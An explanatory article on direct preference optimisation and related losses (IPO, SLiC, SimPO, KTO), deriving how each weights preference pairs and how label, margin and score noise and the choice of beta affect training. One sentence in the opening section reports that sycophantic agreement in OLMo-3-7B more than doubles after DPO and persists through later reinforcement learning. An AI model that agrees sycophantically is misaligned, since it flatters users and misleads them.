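# How sigmoid-based preference losses weight training pairs, and what noise in the reward margin does to them

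## How does a preference pair become a training loss?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then shifts the model towards the picked response and away from the other. The prompt and its two responses form a preference pair, with the picked response labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use these pairs after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT, in which the model imitates written examples), often to train qualities such as style or tact that no program can check.

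Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it, whereas DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant. He adds that reinforcement learning has done slightly better in several comparisons, but that developers keep using DPO because it is simple. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, still call it a standard objective for offline alignment, which means training on a fixed set of pairs. The training recipe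 for the language model Limite 1B, described in its technical report *Limite 1B* (2026), includes one epoch of DPO before reinforcement learning.

The loss function determines how far each preference judgment moves the model. This matters because a large preference set contains careless judgments and mistakes alongside careful judgments, and nobody can check them one by one. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, contrast RLHF and DPO, which rely on subjective human judgments, with training on mathematics and code, where a program can verify the answer. Lambert writes that in most of the popular datasets, a frontier model rather than a person rates the outputs of other models. For 125,000 pairs in the DPO stage of OLMo 3, an open model family, the label depends only on which model wrote each response, with Qwen3-32B supplying the chosen responses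 and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B more than doubles after DPO and persists through the reinforcement learning that follows.

### From comparisons to the log-sigmoid loss

The loss starts from a statistical model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden number r(x, y), its reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge picks y₁ over y₂ is

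P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at t = 0. A reward difference of 0 makes the choice a coin flip, a difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing. The model also leaves room for a judge to pick the worse response now and then without anyone having made a mistake.

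To fit rewards to a dataset by maximum likelihood, choose the rewards that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. If the verdicts are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) per pair, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Each pair then contributes

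−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Standard reward models train on the log-sigmoid loss. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows almost linearly as the chosen response falls further below. The slope of the loss at a pair's reward margin sets that pair's weight in the gradient.

Suppose many judges compare the same two responses, and a share η of them prefer the first. Let u be the fitted reward of the first response minus that of the second. The average loss is −η log σ(u) − (1 − η) log σ(−u), which is lowest at u = log(η/(1 − η)), the log-odds of the preference. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives this result for DPO. If η = 0.73, the best u is about 1, which matches the Bradley-Terry difference. Minimizing the loss therefore recovers the right difference when a pair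 has enough judgments to average over. But most pairs get only one judgment, and then the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the difference grows in favor of the preferred response. Only similar pairs with opposite labels, or the end of training, stop that growth.

### How DPO removes the reward model

In its second stage RLHF looks for the policy π (the language model in training) that maximises

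average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model from which training starts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift.

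Rafailov and colleagues solve this problem on paper. Divide the objective by −β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β.

Then define a new distribution,

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

in which Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π_opt, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π_opt itself: the reference model, with every response scaled up or down according to its reward.

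As a recipe this is useless, because Z(x) runs over every text the model could write. But the formula also works in reverse. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels. What remains of the reward is β log(π/π_ref), the implicit reward. Put the policy in training in the place of π_opt, and the loss for one pair is

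−log σ(u), with u = βΔ and Δ = log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)].

Δ is the policy's log-ratio gap, and u is its margin. The loss is the same one used to train a reward model, except that the reward comes from the policy's own probabilities.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The derivation assumes that the judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The equality between reward and log-ratio holds for the optimal policy, so during training u is only the current estimate of a reward difference, and it can be badly wrong.

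### One pair in numbers

Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities, each a sum over the tokens of a response. Here is an invented pair, some way into training:

| Response | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −122 | −120 | −2 |
| Rejected | −120 | −110 | −10 |

The log-ratio gap is Δ = −2 − (−10) = 8. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used β = 0.1 for a small model, which gives u = βΔ = 0.8. The implied probability that the chosen response wins is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. At the first step of training, the policy and reference were the same model, so Δ was 0 and the loss was log 2, or 0.69. If the annotator had labelled the pair the other way round, u would be −0.8 and the loss would be 1.17.

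Both responses in the table have become less likely than they were at the start of training. Lambert describes this as a frequent outcome of DPO, and it can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. The policy is also still about seven times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one (a log-probability difference of 2). DPO counts a pair as correctly ranked when the chosen response has gained more log-probability, or lost less, than the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

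The effect of β depends on how a recipe computes the log-ratio. *Limite 1B* uses β = 5, fifty times the Bilibili value, but its implicit reward is an average over tokens instead of a sum. For two responses of 100 tokens each, β = 5 on the average is equivalent to β = 0.05 on the sum, which would give the pair above a margin of 0.4. Recipes that differ in this way can be compared by their margins, but not by β alone.

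### Three quantities called a reward margin

The literature uses "reward margin" for at least three quantities. The first is the true reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), which nobody observes. The second is the difference between two scores from an external reward model or AI judge, for which "reward gap" is a safer name. The third is the policy's own margin u, which changes with every training step. But *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses "gap" for a difference in the policy's implicit rewards. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses "explicit reward margin" for the scorer's difference and "implicit reward margin" for the policy's, both as absolute values.

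In theory, if the scorer is right and the policy reaches the optimum, the policy's margin and the reward gap both equal the true difference. On real pairs, they can differ widely. Huang and colleagues show a pair where the reward model scored the chosen response 6.2 higher than the rejected one, while the policy's margin was −5.5. The rejected response was the correct answer, so the policy was right. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found only a weak correlation between reward gaps and policy margins on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of model responses with quality scores. Margins from a 1B and a 3B Llama model correlated strongly with each other, but this doesn't show that the policies are right, since two models from one family can share errors. Reward models aren't a reliable standard either, since pairs that one strong reward model separated as widely as possible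 were often ambiguous under another with a similar leaderboard result.

A scorer's label also omits the size of the gap between the two scores. If the developer calls the higher-scoring response "chosen", a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 6 produce the same label. Huang and colleagues point out that DPO then increases the margin in both cases, without using the gap as a target.

### Label noise, margin noise and score noise

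Label noise means that the chosen and rejected responses are swapped in a fraction ε of the pairs. It changes the recorded preference but not the true reward difference or how u is computed. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) attributes this noise to cognitive errors and social biases, and its noise model requires a rate below one half; at one half, the labels would carry no information. Cho and colleagues add two other causes, AI judges' biases and surface cues such as length or confident wording. They also distinguish reversed pairs from ties, where neither response is clearly better and the label is nearly arbitrary.

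Label noise adds to the randomness already in the Bradley-Terry model. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) first draw a clean label from the Bradley-Terry model, then report it either unchanged or reversed. The first step alone can produce many labels that favour the worse response. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the model differed from their noiseless counterparts, even though ε in the sense used here was zero.

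With human data the two sources are hard to tell apart. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare DPO summaries with those of a reinforcement-learning baseline, two people agreed on 65% of the judgments. Careless annotators would explain that figure, but so would perfectly careful ones if every pair had a true preference of about 77 to 23, because two independent judges would then agree with probability 0.77² + 0.23², or 65%. Looking at individual pairs helps only when the reward margin is large. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best guess from one annotation about whether it was reversed is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|u|)), even when the true margin u is known. That is 31% at a margin of 0.8 and under 1% at a margin of 5.

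Margin noise is random error, with standard deviation s, in the computed value of u, and it can occur even when the preference label is correct. An ordinary language model writes from left to right and gives the exact log-probability of a response in one pass, so its margin is exact apart from rounding. Diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps, cannot compute the log-probability this way. Their developers instead use an evidence lower bound (ELBO) on it, which they estimate by sampling. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) computes the margin from four such estimates, one for each log-probability in the table above, and each has its own sampling error. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) uses 1.5 million preference pairs and estimates each ELBO from a single random sample. Here s measures how much the estimated margin varies around the margin that exact ELBOs would give. The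 difference between that margin and the one from exact log-probabilities is a separate error, which more sampling does not remove.

Score noise is random error in the external scores, so it corrupts the reward gap. Part of the Bilibili dataset of over 100,000 pairs is exposed to it, because Li and colleagues had a reward model score the responses for writing tasks, while people constructed and annotated the pairs for instruction following. Deng and colleagues model the general case by adding an error term to the true reward difference before drawing the label. Their term covers human misjudgment as well as faults in a reward model. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses "score noise" for errors in ratings by language models and observes that pairs with a small gap are more likely to be mislabeled.

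The effect of score noise on the loss depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the scores only decide which response is labeled "chosen", an error matters only when it is large enough to reverse the order of the two responses. These reversals are label noise, and they occur mostly in pairs with close scores. If the developer also uses the gap between the scores as a target for the margin or as a weight on the pair, every error in the gap affects the loss, even when the order stays the same.

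## How much does each pair weigh in the gradient?

At each training step, an optimiser computes the gradient of the loss, a vector with one slope for each model parameter, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. For the log-sigmoid loss, the gradient of one pair is a vector multiplied by a number that depends only on β and the pair's margin.

### Deriving the weight

Start with the slope of the loss in u. The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), and 1 − σ(u) equals σ(−u), so

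d/du [−log σ(u)] = −σ(u)σ(−u)/σ(u) = −σ(−u).

Since u = βΔ, the slope in Δ is −βσ(−u). The frozen reference model adds nothing to the gradient of Δ, which is

∇Δ = ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x).

The chain rule multiplies the two:

∇loss = −βσ(−u) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

A descent step goes against this gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with strength βσ(−u).

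The main text of Rafailov and colleagues' paper has the same formula, but the appendix on the gradient has a different one. The derivation there starts from a loss with the chosen and rejected responses swapped and ends with the weight βσ(u), which would give a pair more weight the better the model already ranked it. Their published code computes the margin as chosen minus rejected, so the error doesn't affect training.

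The weight σ(−u) is the implied probability that the rejected response wins, so a pair gets more weight when its label is less likely. The invented pair with u = 0.8 has a weight of 0.31, and with its labels reversed it would have a weight of 0.69.

| Margin u | Loss −log σ(u) | Weight σ(−u) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

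Every pair starts with a weight of 0.50 because every margin starts at 0, so all pairs are weighted equally until the margins spread out. From there, a pair's weight can at most double, however badly the model misranks it, but if the model ranks the pair well, the weight shrinks toward 0, roughly like exp(−u). The log-sigmoid loss therefore selects mostly by reducing the weight of pairs the model ranks well, and much less by increasing the weight of pairs it gets wrong.

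Rafailov and colleagues argue that the weighting matters because the model can degenerate without it. Their evidence is an "unlikelihood" baseline, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with constant strength. Asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of likelihoods, which continues even when a rejected response is already improbable. They support this explanation with sample outputs, but not with an experiment that varies the weight alone.

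### β sets how selective the weighting is

Take an invented batch of three pairs with log-ratio gaps of −20, 0 and 40. The model misranks one, is undecided about another, and ranks the last correctly by a wide gap. Their shares of the total weight depend on β:

| Δ | u at β = 0.1 | Share of weight | u at β = 0.01 | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 63% | −0.2 | 38% |
| 0 | 0 | 36% | 0 | 34% |
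| 40 | 4 | 1% | 0.4 | 28% |

The well-ranked pair has almost no weight in the gradient at β = 0.1 but nearly as much as the others at β = 0.01, although the policy's probabilities are the same in both cases. As β goes to zero, each pair's share approaches a third. As β grows, the loss divided by β approaches max(−Δ, 0), which is zero for every correctly ranked pair.

The factor β in front of the sigmoid also affects each pair's weight. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the slope in Δ, summed over the batch, from 0.140 to 0.015, but raises the slope for the well-ranked pair from 0.0018 to 0.0040. The derivative of βσ(−βΔ) with respect to β is σ(−u)[1 − uσ(u)], where u = βΔ. It is positive when u is below about 1.28 and negative when u is above that. A small cut in β therefore reduces the weight of pairs below that threshold and increases the weight of pairs above it.

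*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour in SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens, and calls β a filter. When the average log-probability of the chosen response is 0.5 above that of the rejected one, the gradient is close to zero at β = 10 but not at β = 5. Fan and colleagues use this to explain win rates from β-DPO, an earlier study by Wu and colleagues. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43% to 33% on pairs with a small reward gap and rose from 7% to 31% on pairs with a large one. According to Fan and colleagues, a small β lets closely matched pairs contribute evenly, while a large β concentrates training on the misranked pairs in widely separated data. This explanation fits the numbers, but others are possible, because β also sets the penalty on drift from the reference model, and changing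 it can change the size of the training steps.

The choice of β also reflects an assumption about noise. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, divides the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model by a noise scale, which is large when judges choose erratically. Under this model, the β inside DPO's sigmoid becomes the KL coefficient divided by the noise scale. Noisier judges therefore imply a smaller β, which weights the pairs more evenly. The preference data determine only the ratio, so a developer who lowers β could equally be allowing more drift from the reference model or assuming noisier judges.

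### β also changes the step size

With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step is the gradient times a fixed learning rate, making β small enough reduces how far the policy moves from the reference model, even though it also weakens the penalty on drift. At the start of training, the slope of the loss in Δ is −β/2 for every pair, so cutting β by a factor of ten cuts the first steps by the same factor.

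Kruzhilov checked this with a 4B Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. Across a twentyfold range of β, the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant within about 2%. Correct code had to give this result, because the gradient is exactly proportional to β at the first step. It is less obvious how far the policy has moved by the end of training.

Kruzhilov models that with a stopping tolerance τ. Training on a pair effectively stops once its slope βσ(−βΔ) drops below τ, because noise, a shrinking learning rate or the end of the run makes further progress negligible. Setting the slope equal to τ gives exp(βΔ) = β/τ − 1, and so training stops at

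Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, even the initial slope of β/2 is below the tolerance τ, and the policy hardly moves from the reference model. Kruzhilov calls this the dead zone. As β increases past 2τ, the final Δ rises to a peak near β = 4.6τ and then falls. At the peak, βΔ is about 1.28, which is also where raising β stops increasing a pair's weight in the gradient and starts reducing it.

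The HelpSteer3 runs followed this pattern. The table shows part of Kruzhilov's sweep, with drift measured as KL per token and Δ averaged over held-out pairs. The last two columns are computed from the mean Δ.

| β | KL per token | Mean Δ | β × mean Δ | Weight at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
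| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 3.7 | 0.02 |

Drift peaked at an intermediate β, but selectivity kept increasing with β. At β = 0.0005, the average pair still had nearly its starting weight when training ended, but the policy barely moved because the steps were tiny. At β = 0.3, the policy also barely moved, because the pairs reached a large margin u after very little movement, which left the average pair with almost no weight.

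The stopping model predicts the shape of the curve better than its height. Kruzhilov estimates τ at about 0.0006, mainly from the location of the peak. At that value, the model predicts a maximum Δ of about 465, but the observed mean was 152 and the top 5% of pairs exceeded 700. The run at β = 0.001 also drifted noticeably, although the model places it in the dead zone. Kruzhilov notes that both of his estimates of τ come from the sweep they are meant to describe, so their agreement isn't an independent test.

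Most DPO training won't show this peak, because developers usually use Adam or a related optimiser instead of plain SGD. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. If a smaller β shrinks all gradients tenfold, the estimate also shrinks tenfold and the factor cancels. This fails only when the gradients are so small that the stabilising constant in the denominator is no longer negligible. Kruzhilov estimates that Adam's initial steps lose half their size at a β of about 10⁻⁵ in one setup and below 10⁻⁶ in another, both far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. However, Adam doesn't rebalance the pairs within a batch, because it rescales the gradient after their contributions have been added together, so a pair with 1% of the weight still has 1%.

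The loss depends only on the product u = βΔ, so it also does not show how far the policy has moved. A gap of 100 at β = 0.01 gives the same loss, and the same weight σ(−u), as a gap of 50 at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov trained two sets of models on UltraFeedback with these values of β, halving the learning rate for the larger one. From the first epoch on, their validation losses differed by at most 0.005, so comparing losses would have given a developer no reason to prefer either β. Yet the runs with the smaller β had drifted about three times as far in KL. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers, they won 49% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 62% for the runs with the larger β.

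### A loss that separates the two effects

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

(1/β) log[(1 + exp(−βΔ))/2].

He calls this the centred softplus. The constant makes the loss zero at Δ = 0, and the minimum for any fixed β stays where it was. The slope in Δ is now −σ(−βΔ), without the factor of β in front, so every pair starts with a slope of −1/2 regardless of β. In the three-pair batch, each pair's share at each β is unchanged, but the total slope is now 1.40 at β = 0.1 and 1.45 at β = 0.01, instead of differing almost tenfold. β now controls how selective the weighting is, with the step size set by the learning rate. Under the same stopping rule, the dead zone and the peak disappear, and a smaller β always allows a larger final Δ.

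The new loss doesn't produce a better model by itself. With SGD, it takes the same steps at learning rate β × r as standard DPO does at learning rate r, apart from numerical error. Consistent with this, Kruzhilov found no statistically significant difference in benchmark scores between the two losses over eight paired runs on HelpSteer3. However, the new loss allows β and the learning rate to be tuned separately, and the loss curves show which run has moved further.

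In the limit β = 0, the centred softplus becomes −Δ/2, so every pair keeps the same weight throughout training. This is the unlikelihood baseline of Rafailov and colleagues multiplied by one half. Kruzhilov trained with this loss using Adam on HelpSteer3. Training was less stable than in any run with a positive β, but it reached one of the lowest validation losses when he scored all runs on a common scale. That loss measures how well the model separates chosen from rejected responses, which a model can do while writing badly. Still, constant weights evidently don't stop a model from learning the preferences, at least over a limited run.

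### What the weight leaves out

The length of a pair's gradient is βσ(−u) times the length of the vector ∇Δ, which differs from pair to pair. These differences matter more when the pairs' weights are closer to equal. In the three-pair batch at β = 0.1, the misranked pair has 49 times the weight of the well-ranked one, so the well-ranked pair's ∇Δ would have to be more than 49 times as long for that pair to have the larger gradient. At β = 0.01, the misranked pair has only 1.4 times the weight, and a ∇Δ 1.5 times as long is enough to give the well-ranked pair the larger gradient.

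∇Δ also changes during training. In one HelpSteer3 run, Kruzhilov estimates that the length of the batch's average ∇Δ grew by about half in the first epoch, while the logged gradient fell because the sigmoid factor shrank faster. The estimate is rough because he used the mean held-out margin instead of each pair's own margin. Still, it means that a falling gradient doesn't show that the model has become less sensitive to the pairs.

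The direction of the gradient matters as well. Write a for ∇log π(y⁺|x) and b for ∇log π(y⁻|x). Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what a single small step on one pair does to each response:

change in log π(y⁺|x) ≈ C(‖a‖² − a·b),

change in log π(y⁻|x) ≈ C(a·b − ‖b‖²).

C is the learning rate times βσ(−u), and a·b is the dot product, which is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. Each response's change depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The difference between the two changes is C‖a − b‖², so to first order the margin never shrinks. Both responses can still become less likely. Suppose a has length 1, b has length 2, and their dot product is 1.6. The change is then −0.6C for the chosen response and −2.4C for the rejected one, so the margin grows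 even though both fall. This is one way to arrive at the earlier invented pair, where both responses had become less likely than at the start. If the chosen gradient were the longer one, both responses could gain instead. The weight appears only in C, so it scales both changes but can't alter the sign of either.

Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns on a summarisation dataset, with the two log-probabilities rising together in Mistral 7B and falling together in Llama-3 8B. They then trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response became more likely when the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both continued with the same words after the label. The drop was larger for a longer shared ending. The gradients for the shared words were very similar, and those for the contrasting words pointed in opposite directions. Similar wording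 thus seems to drive the effect, but the formula doesn't fully account for this experiment. Yuan and colleagues calculated that the dot product was too small for the chosen response to lose probability, and attributed the mismatch to the approximation.

Pairs also act on one another. With plain SGD, learning rate α and a batch of B pairs, one step changes the log-ratio gap of pair k by approximately

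(αβ/B) Σᵢ σ(−uᵢ) ∇Δᵢ·∇Δₖ,

where the sum runs over every pair in the batch. A pair with a small weight of its own can still gain a larger margin if heavier pairs push in a similar direction. Two nearly identical pairs with opposite labels push against each other, and when their weights and lengths match they cancel. A table of weights shows none of this.

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example where direction probably matters a great deal. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7B to 72B parameters with DPO on programming tasks. The chosen responses were verified solutions from GPT-4o, and the rejected ones were programs that had failed a test. Only the source of the rejected programs varied. At every size, training on failures from smaller models worked better than training on the model's own failures. For a 14B model, replacing its own failures with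 those of a 1B Llama model raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%.

Cai and colleagues analyse this with a simplified model of DPO, in which each pair pushes the parameters along the difference between the features of its two responses. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and each pair contrasts the correct program with a wrong one. A program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one in exactly what the student has to learn. A program that returns the largest number but never less than zero shares most of the solution, so the difference contains little of it. Both pairs start with a weight of 0.5, so any advantage one has at the first step must come from the feature differences. After that, the margins grow at different rates and the weights diverge, so the final success rates reflect both the feature differences and the weights.

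## How do other loss functions weight the same pairs?

The weight σ(−u) comes from one particular choice of loss, and other losses give the same pair a different weight. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put the common choices into one family. They treat ranking a pair as a classification problem with two possible answers. Ideally, training would minimise the number of misranked pairs, but that number changes only when a margin crosses zero, so it has no useful slope. Classification research has long replaced it with convex functions, and generalised preference optimisation (GPO) applies any such function f to the margin:

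loss = f(u), with u = βΔ, and weight = −f′(u).

DPO is the case f(u) = −log σ(u). GPO also requires f′(0) < 0, so that the first step raises the margin. Because a convex function's slope never decreases as u grows, a pair's weight never increases. A misranked pair in GPO therefore always weighs at least as much as a well-ranked one.

### Slope and curvature at zero

Every DPO margin starts at zero, so early in training the loss is close to its second-order expansion there. Averaged over the pairs, this is

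f(0) + βf′(0) · average of Δ + ½β²f″(0) · average of Δ².

The slope term is the preference signal. Because f′(0) is negative, this term lowers the loss as Δ grows. When f″(0) is positive, the curvature term grows as Δ moves away from zero in either direction, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model. For the log-sigmoid loss, the slope is −1/2 and the curvature is 1/4, so the weight is approximately 1/2 − u/4. This gives 0.25 at u = 1, close to the true 0.27, but −0.5 at u = 4, where the true weight is still slightly positive.

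Completing the square turns the expansion into a squared loss whose β is the original β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. That ratio is 1/2 for the log-sigmoid loss, so DPO at β = 0.1 starts out like a squared loss at β = 0.05. DPO therefore needs twice the β of the squared loss to hold the policy equally close to the reference.

The pull differs from the KL penalty of RLHF because it averages Δ² over responses in the dataset, while the KL divergence is averaged over the policy's own responses. Tang and colleagues show that the gradients of the two penalties agree up to a constant if the pairs come from the current policy, but can differ on a fixed dataset. In summarisation runs with the squared loss, the two penalties rose together while the policy stayed near the reference, but the relation weakened when a small β let the policy move far from it.

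### Squared and hinge losses

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the squared loss (u − 1)², with weight 2(1 − u). The weight falls linearly to zero at a target margin of 1 and is negative beyond it, where a training step shrinks the margin. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), IPO addresses DPO's tendency to overfit when preferences are deterministic. If all judges agree on a pair, the squared loss has its minimum at u = 1, while the log-sigmoid loss keeps falling as u grows. If a share η of judges prefer the first response, the squared loss has its minimum at u = 2η − 1. For η = 0.73 that is 0.46, compared with 1 for the log-sigmoid loss.

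Papers write the IPO loss in two ways that need different learning rates. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) gives (Δ − 1/(2τ))², and the other form is (βΔ − 1)². With τ = β/2, both have their minimum at Δ = 1/β, but the first loss is 1/β² times as large as the second. At β = 0.1, the initial slope in Δ has size 20 in the first form and 0.2 in the second. With plain SGD, lowering β therefore makes the first steps larger in the first form and smaller in the second.

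A simplified version of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, which in GPO's notation is max(0, 1 − u). Its weight is 1 below the target of u = 1 and 0 above it, so a pair at u = −4 gets the same weight as one at u = 0.9. The original SLiC compares log-probabilities directly, without a reference model, and adds an SFT term, as *SimPER* (2025) describes. The SFT term continues to train the model after the hinge's weight drops to zero.

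Tang and colleagues illustrate the effect of a target with a toy policy that chooses among three responses. The data always rank the responses in the same order, the reference model gives them equal probability, and β is 1. Under the log-sigmoid loss, the policy learns to choose the top response every time, because the weight shrinks but never reaches zero. Under the squared and hinge losses, it stays closer to the reference.

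### An offset inside the sigmoid

SimPO keeps the log-sigmoid but subtracts a constant γ from the margin u, which is β times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. Its loss is −log σ(u − γ) and its weight is σ(γ − u), the DPO curve moved to the right by γ. A pair therefore has a weight of one half when u = γ rather than u = 0.

DPO also has a kind of offset. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) writes DPO's margin as β times the policy's log-probability difference minus an offset, which is β times the reference model's difference. In the earlier invented pair, the policy's difference was −2 and the reference's was −10, so at β = 0.1 the offset is −1 and the margin is −0.2 + 1 = 0.8. The offset varies from pair to pair, and when it is negative, DPO may reduce the pull on a pair before the policy assigns the chosen response a higher probability than the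 rejected one. A fixed positive γ avoids this, but the loss then keeps pulling on pairs the policy already ranks correctly. *AMaPO* calls these failures underfitting and overfitting, respectively, and proposes a large offset for misranked pairs and none for correctly ranked ones.

In the *SimPO* (2024) experiments, raising γ increased the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell. A larger γ also lowered the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses, so the model could rank pairs better while writing worse text.

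### The bare sigmoid and KTO

Removing the logarithm from DPO's loss leaves the bare sigmoid loss, f(u) = σ(−u). It lies between 0 and 1, and its weight is

−f′(u) = σ(u)σ(−u).

This is a bell-shaped curve with a peak of 0.25 at u = 0. It equals DPO's weight multiplied by σ(u), the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. This extra factor is close to 1 for well-ranked pairs, so it barely changes their weight, but it is close to 0 for badly misranked pairs.

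The bare sigmoid loss is not convex, because its slope flattens again below zero, so it falls outside GPO. Its curvature at u = 0 is zero, so the second-order expansion has no term that pulls the policy towards the reference model. The losses for a label and its opposite always add to 1, and this symmetry makes the loss somewhat tolerant of randomly flipped labels.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) applies the same curve to single responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives the method from prospect theory, a model of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less to them. The theory's standard formula uses a power function, which made training numerically unstable, so *KTO* replaces it with a sigmoid.

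*SLIME* (2026) gives the resulting loss as λ_D(1 − σ(v)) for a desirable response and λ_Uσ(v) for an undesirable one. Here v = β(log(π/π_ref) − z₀), where log(π/π_ref) is the response's log-ratio. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the KL divergence, computed from mismatched prompts and responses in the same batch. The constants λ_D and λ_U let a developer compensate for having many more examples of one kind than the other.

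KTO's weight in v is σ(v)σ(−v) times λ_D or λ_U. KTO doesn't need pairs, and if a developer splits a pair into two examples, they can get different weights. In the earlier invented pair, with log-ratios of −2 and −10, β = 0.1, z₀ = 0 and λ_D = λ_U = 1, KTO gives the chosen response a weight of 0.25 and the rejected one 0.20, while DPO gives both 0.31.

### The weights side by side

The table lists −f′(u), with a SimPO offset of γ = 1. The KTO row uses v in place of u and is for a desirable response with λ_D = 1.

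| Loss | Formula | u = −4 | u = −1 | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid (DPO) | −log σ(u) | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| Squared (IPO) | (u − 1)² | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − u) | 1 | 1 | 1 | jumps from 1 to 0 | 0 |
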